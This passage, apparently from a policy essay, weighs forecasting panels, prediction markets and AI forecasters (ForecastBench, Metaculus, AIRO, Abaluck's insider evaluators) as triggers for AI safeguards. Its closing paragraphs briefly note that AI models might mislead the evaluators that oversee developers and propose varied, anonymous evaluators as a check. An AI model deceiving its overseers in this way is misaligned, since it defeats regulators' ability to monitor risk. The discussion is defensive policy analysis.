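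Scoring rules don't solve this problem, and in the short run they can favour forecasters who underestimate a risk. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. In a quiet year, a forecaster who says 0% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, and one who correctly says 2% gets 0.0004. There is an 82% chance that the first forecaster will be ahead after ten years. When the catastrophe happens, the first scores 1 and the second 0.9604, which cancels the first's advantage from 99 quiet years. An organiser who used the scores to choose a panel before then would probably have removed the forecasters who correctly said 2%.

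In the 2022 tournament, the institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters, who might also have better judgement about larger risks, were neither consistently more worried nor consistently less worried than the others.

The institute had reason to expect difficulties, because *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already described forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to existential risks. Feedback on accuracy is slow, and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The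 result will be some evidence of who understood the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence of who was right about the chance of disaster.

### The dispute over forecasting's value

In 2026 these weaknesses became part of an argument over whether forecasting research deserves its funding. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a forum post by a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, estimated that effective altruist donors, who try to give where it does the most good, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The post found little evidence that the money had improved any important decision. It argued that other causes had led to new laws or saved lives, while forecasting felt productive mostly because it was an enjoyable game. It also argued that if forecasts were so useful, funders would pay for answers to important questions instead of for more platforms.

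The institute's chief executive replied that forecasting had fallen far short of his hopes and that the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI capabilities had been underwhelming. He thought it useful to document the underestimates, but more useful to find experts whom decision-makers should trust. His main defence was that people already base major decisions on predictions about AI, so it is worth recording precise forecasts and checking whose come true. As one public example of the institute's influence, he said the 2022 tournament had helped persuade the funder Coefficient Giving to pay for better benchmarks, because participants had predicted that AI would soon master most existing ones.

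Other replies defended forecasting for different reasons. A grant adviser at Founders Pledge, who is also a superforecaster, agreed that enthusiasm for forecasting had exceeded the evidence, and doubted that any major institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on 63%. But people he had interviewed about a forecasting programme at a security think tank valued the process more than the numbers, because it made analysts ask precise questions and discuss their disagreements openly. This benefit does not help much with a safeguard trigger, which depends on the number.

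One commenter made the more serious criticism that superforecasters were wrong to consider extinction from AI unlikely, citing a figure of 1% from the 2022 tournament. The commenter also argued that the institute's advice had plausibly made companies' safety frameworks worse. The chief executive answered that superforecasters and experts had been fairly close on biological and cyber risks, the main subjects of that advice. The two groups were also close in LEAP's results on major AI harms, with superforecasters slightly more worried.

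The two groups can agree and still be wrong, since both underestimated AI's progress. But no one, including the critic, has a tested record of forecasting extinction. The criticism is strongest where forecasters think catastrophe is unlikely because they expect AI to advance slowly. Organisers can check that expectation within a year or two, and if it proves wrong, they should ask the forecasters to reconsider the risk.

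## Prediction markets as a trigger

A forecasting panel updates its estimates only when somebody runs another survey. In a prediction market, anyone who thinks the current forecast is wrong can at any time try to make money by correcting it. A regulator could check the price every day and require a safeguard once it had stayed above an agreed level. Markets could plausibly provide useful prices on whether a dangerous capability will arrive within a year or so. They are much less suited to forecasting catastrophes, distant events or the effects of a safeguard.

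### From a trade to an obligation

*Designing Markets for Prediction* (2010) describes a contract that pays out if the United States has a confirmed case of avian flu before a certain date. A safeguard trigger could use a contract that pays $1 if a trial finds within twelve months that an AI model at least doubles novices' success at laboratory tasks.

Suppose this contract trades at 15 cents and a virologist thinks the chance is 30%. She buys 1,000 contracts, which uses up the cheapest offers and raises the price to 25 cents. At an average price of 20 cents, she spends $200 for an expected payout of $300, but she loses the $200 if no trial finds such an effect. Anyone who thinks she is wrong can sell at 25 cents and push the price back down. The price settles where nobody wants to stake more money on moving it, so observers read it as the traders' combined probability.

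The rule might then require the developer to start building filters once the 30-day average price reaches 20 cents. Using an average makes it unlikely that a single large purchase on a day with little trading would trigger the obligation.

A price can also differ from what traders believe. An insurer that would lose money in an outbreak might buy contracts as protection, knowingly paying 20 cents for a 15% chance of receiving $1. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh, 2026) mentions this kind of bias and the risk that amateur traders follow one another and move the price for no good reason.

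### Markets that depend on a decision

To find out what a safeguard would achieve, the organisers need conditional markets, in which the exchange cancels every trade and refunds the money if a stated condition is not met. For example, they could open two markets on whether an AI-assisted attack will kill at least 100 people within a year. The exchange would refund trades in the first market if the developer decides against a filter, and trades in the second if the developer adopts one.

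In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed letting such prices guide government. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and traders would bet on its future value with and without a proposed policy. If the prices clearly showed that traders expected welfare to be higher with the policy, it would become law. Hanson argues that people who know little either stay out of a betting market or lose their money, while people who spot an error profit by correcting it. He cites markets that predicted Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts, and orange juice futures that improved on government weather forecasts. Those markets covered ordinary events whose outcomes were soon known, so traders could learn from their mistakes and collect their winnings.

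### Catastrophes and distant events

A contract that pays out if humans go extinct is worthless even to a buyer who is right, because nobody will be alive to collect. Its price should therefore be near zero however likely extinction is. A contract on an epidemic that kills 100,000 people doesn't have this problem, since nearly all the traders and probably the exchange would survive.

One way around the problem is to reverse the order of payment. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within a year could charge 90 cents for each promise to pay $1 at the end of the year, and spend the money now. The buyer has to trust the seller to repay, and if an exchange demanded a full deposit as security, the seller would have no reason to take part. Another way is to pay early traders according to how closely they match later ones, so that nobody needs to observe the event. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026)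 concludes that these self-resolving markets give truthful answers only if the traders have a common prior, meaning they would all assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. People who disagree about extinction from AI often disagree even after reading the same evidence. The most practical approach is to trade contracts on earlier and more ordinary events, such as a laboratory result or a small attack.

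Those contracts still tie up money. *How AI will save prediction markets* gives the example of a skilled trader who could expect to earn 5% by correcting a price over a year. If US government bonds pay 6%, the trader buys bonds and the price stays wrong.

The possible error grows with time. Suppose that every trader agrees that an event has probability p, the contract pays out in T years, the exchange pays no interest on deposits, and bonds pay a yearly rate i. Nobody who plans to hold the contract to the end can beat the bonds by correcting a price anywhere between

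p / (1 + i)ᵀ and 1 − (1 − p) / (1 + i)ᵀ

The first figure is the most that a buyer would pay. The second is the price above which it becomes worthwhile to bet against the event. With bonds at 4%, the ranges are:

| Time to payout | True chance 20% | True chance 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 19 to 23 cents | 0.3 to 4 cents |
| 5 years | 16 to 34 cents | 0.2 to 18 cents |
| 10 years | 14 to 46 cents | 0.2 to 33 cents |

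A 20% trigger on a one-year capability contract would be only slightly unreliable. But the biological risk panels put the yearly chance of a major epidemic at 0.3%, and a contract on such an epidemic could trade at 4 cents even if every trader accepted the panels' estimate. That price would meet a 1% trigger while reflecting little except interest rates.

The simplest remedy is for the exchange to pay interest on deposits. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for forecasts reaching to mid-century, takes other remedies from futures markets. Traders could sell their positions before the question resolves, and the exchange could credit gains and losses as prices move. Someone who bought at 10 cents would receive 15 cents when the price rose to 25, instead of waiting decades. The proposal also includes periodic interim settlements. Early payments help only if the interim prices are sound, and a trader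 who expects to sell next year may care more about what other traders will think then than about whether the event will happen.

### Conditional prices and causes

Conditional markets have a deeper problem that heavy trading and interest on deposits would not fix. Suppose a developer's new model has a 20% chance of being very dangerous and an 80% chance of being fairly safe. A filter would halve the chance of a serious attack in either case.

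| Chance of a serious attack | Fairly safe model | Dangerous model | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 1% | 20% | 4.8% |
| With the filter | 0.5% | 10% | 2.4% |

The developer will run private tests and adopt the filter only if they show that the model is dangerous. Traders know this policy but not the test results. In the market that counts only if the developer adopts the filter, the correct price is 10 cents, because adoption would mean that the model is dangerous. In the market that counts only if the developer does not adopt it, the correct price is 1 cent. A regulator who compared the two prices would conclude that the filter makes an attack ten times as likely, although it halves the risk.

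These prices reflect P(attack | filter), the probability of an attack given that one observes a filter. A decision requires P(attack | do(filter)), the probability if somebody imposes the filter regardless of the test results. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* raised this objection to Hanson's proposal in 2015. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight compares the problem to the finding that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. People with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself helps only a little.

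The same bias affects proposals for regulating AI. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, gives an example of a fully specified forecast: the probability that an AI-assisted incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI deploys a future model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. OpenAI would presumably be more willing to omit the safeguards if its tests had found little danger. A low forecast could therefore reflect those expected test results, so it wouldn't show that omitting the safeguards was safe. Abaluck accepts that regulators ultimately need to know how each policy would change the risk, and presents conditional forecasts as a way to tell that some action is needed, but not which.

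The bias can remain even if the developer promises to follow the prices, as Dynomight shows with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is heads. The organisers will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund trades on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader who expects others to find out which way coin B lands should pay more for B. If it always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. In the same way, an unproven safeguard could trade above a reliable one.

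In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices can be biased in this way but considers the problem avoidable. It arises when new information comes out after traders set the price but before the decision is made. Hanson would let people with the decision-maker's information trade, and would have the decision-maker announce just beforehand when the decision will be made. If the timing is uncertain, a new market could open before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. An experiment with the two coins supports part of this reply. Traders at first bid coin B far above coin A, but the prices were right by the time the market closed, after the organiser had revealed the truth about B.

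Under Hanson's remedy, the developer would publish its test results, let trading continue for a few days, and then immediately decide whether to use the filter. If the model was dangerous, the prices would be 10 cents with the filter and 20 cents without it, correctly showing that the filter halves the risk. The remedy works only to the extent that the developer discloses what it knows. If the developer withheld one alarming result, part of the bias would return.

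### Keeping traders honest

Traders in a decision market may do better by lying, even without hidden information. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's true chance is only 1/3.

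The market uses a version of the Brier score to pay traders for improving on the previous forecast. If this trader honestly lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, the company invests in wind. The trader then earns nothing, because they had nothing to add to the wind forecast and nobody will observe how solar would have done. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, the worse option, and the trader earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010, and *Carroll Mechanisms* describes their result as showing that even a neutral trader with full information can gain by causing a bad choice.

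Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reliably reward honesty only if every option has some chance of being selected, even those forecast to do badly. The organisers must also divide each trader's score by the probability they gave to selecting the chosen option. If that probability was 2%, they multiply the score by 50, so forecasts about rarely chosen options matter as much on average as any others. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question from each exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might pick any of them and gives the rarely chosen ones proportionally more weight.

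This is a severe condition for AI safeguards. If the dangerous model in the earlier example had a 2% chance of release without the filter, the overall chance of an attack would rise only from 10% to 10.2%. But if the draw came out that way, the developer would have to knowingly release a dangerous model without protection. Traders would also need deposits large enough to cover losses 50 times the normal size. Random selection is easier to accept when choosing between two filters that both seem adequate, or when deciding which group of users gets a new protection first.

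Researchers have looked for more practical designs. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) works out how to reward traders properly in a market based on ordinary buying and selling, which makes the market easier to use but still requires the random choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes mechanisms that would remove the random choice. Chen and colleagues propose having a single expert recommend an action and paying the expert more the better the outcome is for the decision-maker. This also requires no random choice, but it gives the regulator a recommendation instead of a probability to compare with a trigger. The payment would also have to reflect the safeguard's cost, or the expert would recommend every available precaution.

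None of this affects a plain contract on whether a capability will arrive, as long as the exchange pays out regardless of what the developer decides. A market is therefore better suited to estimating p, the probability of the capability, than s, the fraction by which a safeguard cuts the risk.

### AI contracts on the market today

*How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that trading on prediction markets, on subjects that include sports and celebrity weddings, exceeded $20 billion in January 2026. In early 2025 the monthly total was $1.2 billion. Contracts on AI attract a very small share of trading.

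One of the busier AI contracts on Polymarket, a large exchange, was on which company would have the best model at the end of January 2026. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* lists $29 million in total trading across 25 companies. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI, accounted for about $7.5 million of that but did not win. Volume counts trades on both sides, so this doesn't mean that many traders expected Meituan to win, but it does show that heavy trading is not always concentrated where the uncertainty is. According to Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December*, a similar contract on the second-best model at the end of December 2025 drew $2 million in trading and paid out on Google.

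Both contracts relied on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers users prefer. A high rank is weak evidence about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. If two companies tied, the one first in alphabetical order won.

Contracts with later dates can have very little trading. In late July 2026, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* showed Google at 12 cents for the end of the year on $1,400 of trading, and OpenAI at 9 cents on $194. Two placeholders, Company B and Company D, were at 50 cents each although nobody had traded them. Only one company can win, so the prices should add up to no more than $1, but these four added up to $1.21. If a safeguard were triggered automatically by such prices, a developer could be required to act because of a default price that no trade had set.

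A recent example for incidents is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which covered critical infrastructure in any G20 country before July 2026. It ran on a public platform where people gave probabilities without trading. The criteria were several hundred words long and counted AI-written phishing messages as AI involvement and a two-hour outage as disruption. The 67 participants ended at 4%, and the event did not happen, which gives a good Brier score of 0.0016, though one question is little evidence of skill. The question shows that forecasters can handle a detailed definition of an AI incident without any money at stake.

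### Paying for better markets

Fradkin and colleagues propose that AI companies, other large technology firms and charitable donors pay for well-funded markets on AI's effects. They consider Polymarket's AI questions too coarse, and want contracts on specific tests and abilities as well as on employment and wages in different occupations, one, two and five years ahead. If traders expected rapid gains in ability but little change in employment, for instance, comparing the two kinds of contract would show that they were predicting slow adoption.

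The money is needed because traders avoid empty markets, which then stay empty. A sponsor can offer to trade on both sides and accept the risk of losses, or pay other people to post competitive offers. Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule, a standard formula for automated trading, shows what the first approach would cost. Raising the price from p to q costs a trader

b × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

where b is an amount the sponsor chooses. With b at $100, about $12.50 is enough to move a price from 15 to 25 cents and so meet a 20% trigger. With b at $100,000 it takes about $12,500, and a sponsor who opened the market at 15 cents could lose at most about $190,000. That is a tenth of the cost of the laboratory trial with novices. The price would be much less noisy, though $12,500 is still little to a company with a product at stake.

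Fradkin and colleagues do not know how much sponsorship a reliable price would require. *How AI will save prediction markets* describes a free-rider problem, since the price is public and every company benefits from it whether or not it pays. A reader of the proposal warned that a few large sponsors with similar views could produce a steady price that suggested high confidence but contained no new information. Sponsorship would help most if it attracted traders who win through skill, since they hold only about 3% of Polymarket accounts.

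The proposal also sets four conditions for a contract. Its outcome must be verifiable, the data must stay available in the same form, no trader should be able to change the result, and enough people must care to trade it. Abaluck's GPT-7 example would have difficulty meeting the first, because it is hard to verify that the model was a substantial cause of the deaths. A contract on whether a developer will declare that it has reached its own capability threshold would fail the second and third, since the company controls both the announcement and the outcome. A contract on an independent laboratory's score for each new model on a fixed test, such as the virology test discussed earlier, would meet the conditions better. Few people follow such tests, however, so a sponsor's money would help most in attracting traders.

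### Markets inside AI companies

A developer's own employees are the people best placed to predict its next model. Abaluck suggests that companies run internal markets and give employees starting money that they must use to trade, which would ensure that the markets have traders. An engineer who had seen a model's early test results could then move the price without confronting a manager or publishing anything.

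Hewlett-Packard's experience with forecasting printer sales is encouraging, but a sales forecast does not oblige a company to delay its product. Employees who own shares in an AI developer might lose far more from a delayed release than they could win by forecasting it correctly. According to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), markets become more accurate with more traders, but the internal markets tried by Google, Microsoft and the CIA were all small. The company would also control who took part and could close the market. An internal price could be a useful warning to managers and, if the company shared it, to a regulator, but it would not be an independent trigger.

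### When the forecasting platform closes

A trigger needs an institution that will last as long as the obligation. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which hosted the question on AI-enabled cyberattacks, has ended, and only a read-only archive remains. In May 2025, RAND said it aimed to make the initiative the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). RAND was still settling questions in late July 2026.

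The platform had many participants, with 3,433 people submitting 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions over seven seasons. It had also changed hands twice. It started as Foretell at Georgetown University and then became INFER at the University of Maryland. Smaller projects are just as fragile. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* announced the end of two forecasting sites after the head of the nonprofit that ran them took a job at Google DeepMind.

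A commercial exchange is funded by trading fees, but it can drop a contract that few people trade. If a regulator relied on a twelve-month contract, the exchange would have to keep opening new ones and stay in business long enough to settle them. The regulator could ask for several years' funding in advance and name a second host in the rule. RAND's archive preserves 298 scored questions and forecasters' rankings by username, so a successor could at least try to recruit the top-ranked forecasters.

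The rule must also cover what happens if the forecasts stop. The safest default is that, until a new source of forecasts is running, existing safeguards stay in force and the developer prepares any that are still pending. Otherwise a developer that sponsored the market could escape its obligations by withdrawing its funding.

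## AI systems as the independent forecasters

An AI forecasting system is cheap enough for a regulator to update every forecast each week, and it can cover hundreds of combinations of event, deadline and severity. Alexander points out that a team of superforecasters would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars to study one problem. Public markets cover only a small range of questions. An AI system might also read documents that a developer would never show to an outside person, if the regulator ran it on an isolated computer and released only the probabilities.

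On ordinary questions with near deadlines, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as top human forecasters. There is less evidence about their accuracy on questions about AI itself and about the effects of a safeguard. Most of these systems also run on models made by the companies that the trigger would bind.

### How ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting. Every two weeks it gives AI systems 500 questions about events that have not happened yet, so the models cannot have seen the answers in training, as Epoch AI notes. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Many of these concern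 one-off events, such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia, so past data help less in predicting them.

The institute converts Brier scores into an index:

Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports forecasting scores on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best AI system 68.8, an ordinary person 62.8, and a language model with no special tuning just over 61. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that did not would also score 68.9.

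Several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards anything irrelevant or outdated, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

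The institute compared each system with the superforecasters using a bootstrap test, which draws many random samples from the resolved questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap in accuracy each time. This shows how much the gap depends on which questions were asked. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, all well above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

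A high p-value shows only that the available questions do not reveal a difference between the two. The superforecasters could still be slightly better, with the sample too small to show it. The institute cautioned that the results could change as more questions resolve, and said they fit parity better than an AI lead.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but outsiders can check much of its case.

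The first problem is that the human scores are old. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and AI systems have been answering different ones since. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Harford wrote in his October column that the human forecasts were still being collected, and the institute does not appear to have published any results by early December.

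Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. It considers many of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, too easy to answer from databases. A respondent to one of the institute's surveys adds, in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that with so many AI systems tested, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

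For a safeguard trigger, the possibility that a model is copying market prices matters more. Forecasters on ForecastBench see a recent market price with each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Such a model may add almost no information beyond the price, and a regulator asking about an unusual laboratory trial may have no market price to give it.

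*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the prices that forecasters had seen. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was clearly more accurate after correcting for multiple tests. The two that came closest to beating the price were Cassi's system, with an index of 76.6 on market questions, and the superforecasters, with 75.6. Someone who copied every price would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so both they and Cassi's system probably added some judgement, though only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved.

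Without the market price, the typical index of ForecastBench's own simple models fell from 68.1 to 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. These models lack the tools of a full forecasting system, so the score of a system like Cassi's would probably drop less. A regulator should still test any AI forecaster on questions that have no market price before relying on it.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market. The system's written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market's figure was in the low 90s, and the AI's was at one point below 90%.

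A regulator should not certify an AI forecaster by requiring a fixed score on the published index. Between spring and summer 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the changing pool of questions the institute uses to scale it. It would be safer to require a comparison with people on the same questions.

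### A contest on the same questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs such a comparison. It selects its Pro Forecasters for their past accuracy and clear reasoning. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten of them had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The AI systems, or bots, answered the same questions but could not see the Pros' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

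Score = 100 × ln(q₁ / q₂)

where q₁ is the probability that the bot team gave to the actual outcome and q₂ is the probability that the Pro team gave to it. A negative average means that the Pros were more accurate.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
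| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one percent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so it is no real evidence that the Pros were better. Four of the ten Pros still finished ahead of every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring.

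These results address Good Judgment's complaints about old human scores and isolated forecasters. They also show the value of selecting the best bots, since the bot team had only the top ten and a team of all 274 would have scored −12.08. Metaculus chooses its bot team using questions that the Pros do not answer, so luck on the shared questions does not affect which bots are chosen. A regulator could choose its AI forecasters in the same way.

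### Forecasts about AI and about safeguards

An AI system's ability to match superforecasters is weak evidence that it will forecast AI progress well, because Alexander notes that both have underestimated that progress. A regulator who replaced a panel of superforecasters with equally accurate AI systems might spend less but still get the warning just as late.

AI systems are also weak at conditional forecasts, which safeguard decisions depend on. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found them significantly less accurate than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. The institute expects a better measurement within a few months.

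AI systems may eventually help with the problem that made conditional markets misleading, where adopting a filter was itself a sign that the model was dangerous. Alexander explains that a forecaster can approximate a causal answer by combining many conditional forecasts. In the earlier example, the new model had an 80% chance of being fairly safe and a 20% chance of being dangerous. An AI system could forecast the chance of an attack separately for each case and then weight the answers:

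With the filter: 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%

Without the filter: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%

This correctly shows that the filter halves the risk. With ten yes-or-no background facts instead of one, the forecaster would need estimates for 1,024 combinations, which is reasonable to ask of an AI system but not of a person. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a fact that affects both the decision and the risk.

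Nobody can replay the real world to check such forecasts, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. This shows the true effect of the change, which they can compare with the AI's forecast. Success in the game would be encouraging but would not show that the AI knew enough about biological attacks to identify the relevant facts.

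### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes automated forecasts of catastrophe. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September. AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

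The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from four AI models each week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts. The institute describes automated forecasting as a supplement to human panels.

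The main questions are about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The institute had asked LEAP, its human panel, similar questions a few months earlier.

| Catastrophe | AIRO, September 2026 | Median LEAP expert |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
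| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Almost all of the disagreement between the AI models and the experts for 2050 is about the risk from AI. Subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves about 2.5% for other causes in AIRO and 2.2% in LEAP, though subtracting medians gives only a rough answer. A trigger set at a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 would be met under AIRO but not under LEAP. There is no record of past catastrophes caused by AI to show which forecast is better calibrated.

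The forecast for the next 12 months would be a poor trigger. It is 0.01%, so even a tenfold increase would bring it to only 0.1%, and probabilities this small are hard to check or even to state consistently. The remaining risk up to the end of 2030 averages about 0.14% a year, so the models' forecasts imply a sharp rise after the first year, which a regulator looking only one year ahead would almost entirely miss.

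With four forecasts, the median is the average of the middle two. For 2050, the lowest was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. If the other two were both 6% and an update lowered one of them to 1.5%, the median would fall from 6% to 3.75%, even though nothing outside the forecasting system had changed. New models will also enter the group as they overtake old ones on the ECI. Before letting the median trigger a safeguard, a regulator should run the old and new models side by side to see whether a shift came from events or from the change of forecaster.

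AIRO also links the risk to AI progress. The models forecast the top ECI score six months ahead, then estimate the probability of catastrophe assuming faster or slower progress than forecast. In September, their median forecast for March 10, 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. That factor would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

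The human experts gave a much wider range, from 0.08% if AI progress is slow to 1% if it is rapid. The two results are not directly comparable, since LEAP's scenarios cover progress up to 2030 and AIRO's condition covers only six months. But AIRO's version has the practical advantage that anyone can look up the score in March 2027 and see whether the models raise their forecasts as they had predicted. The human panels on biological risk showed little sign of such an increase after AI matched the expert virologists.

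The white paper published with AIRO also contains preliminary forecasts for different policy scenarios. These forecasts are closer to what a regulator needs, but they depend on the kind of conditional reasoning that AI systems have been worst at.

### Abaluck's proposal for AI evaluators

AIRO's models work from public information, whereas Abaluck would give AI forecasters inside access and their forecasts legal force. A government agency, or an outside body working for one, would build several forecasting systems from leading AI models. These "evaluators" would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each would independently estimate the probability of specific disasters 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, assuming the developer continued its current plans. If the probability passed a set level, the developer would have to pause development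 of its most advanced models while people carried out an extensive audit.

The aim of forecasting is to act before a dangerous capability appears in tests. No human inspector could read everything a large developer produces each week, but an AI evaluator might notice from early training results that a model was improving unusually fast at biology, months before its release.

The proposal also includes a condition for resuming work. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is a 2% chance of a biological disaster within a year, and the evaluators' forecast rises to 3%. The developer stops work, which immediately lowers the chance of a disaster but doesn't show that it would be safe to continue. The evaluators must therefore forecast the risk if work resumes. If better safeguards bring that forecast down to 1% and it stays below the limit for an agreed period, the developer can restart.

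Every forecast needs five parts, specified as precisely as in a prediction market contract. The table breaks Abaluck's GPT-7 example into these parts, alongside an invented question that would resolve much sooner.

| Part | Disaster forecast | Test of the evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards | A developer supplies its newest model for a laboratory trial by March 2027 |
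| Event and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people | At least 20% of novices with the model complete the core tasks |
| Deadline | June 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Scope | Worldwide | Participants in one registered trial |
| Causal role of the model | Access to GPT-7 was necessary or a substantial factor | The success rate is at least twice that of novices with only the internet |

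Questions with early answers are essential because the disaster forecasts may never be tested. Abaluck wants evaluators to show first that inside information lets them beat public forecasts of release dates, unreleased models' test scores, or company valuations after a release. They would then forecast events more closely related to the dangers. For example, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had sped up the training of a small neural network about 52 times, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. Evaluators could predict how much future models would speed up the training of larger systems. They could also predict biosecurity failures short of a disaster, or how often an AI could persuade people to take an action that requires a sacrifice.

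On both kinds of question, the evaluators would have to outperform superforecasters or prediction markets. Until they did, Abaluck would supplement their forecasts with less frequent ones from superforecasters. His June 2026 analysis found that the best language models forecast as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters. The later results from ForecastBench and Metaculus are more favourable, but they do not test the main assumption that private records would improve an AI system's forecasts.

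To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in secure environments with no outgoing internet connection. They would release only probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator. This would make it harder for one company to learn another's methods, but a developer ordered to stop would not automatically learn why. The developer would need some way to challenge a mistake, perhaps through auditors with access to the sealed explanation.

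Developers might respond by hiding information. Abaluck proposes regular audits to check that records are complete, and penalties for deliberate concealment, ranging from fines to loss of permission to train models and criminal charges. AI models might also mislead the evaluators. He would reduce this risk by using evaluators of varied origin and keeping their identities from the developers.

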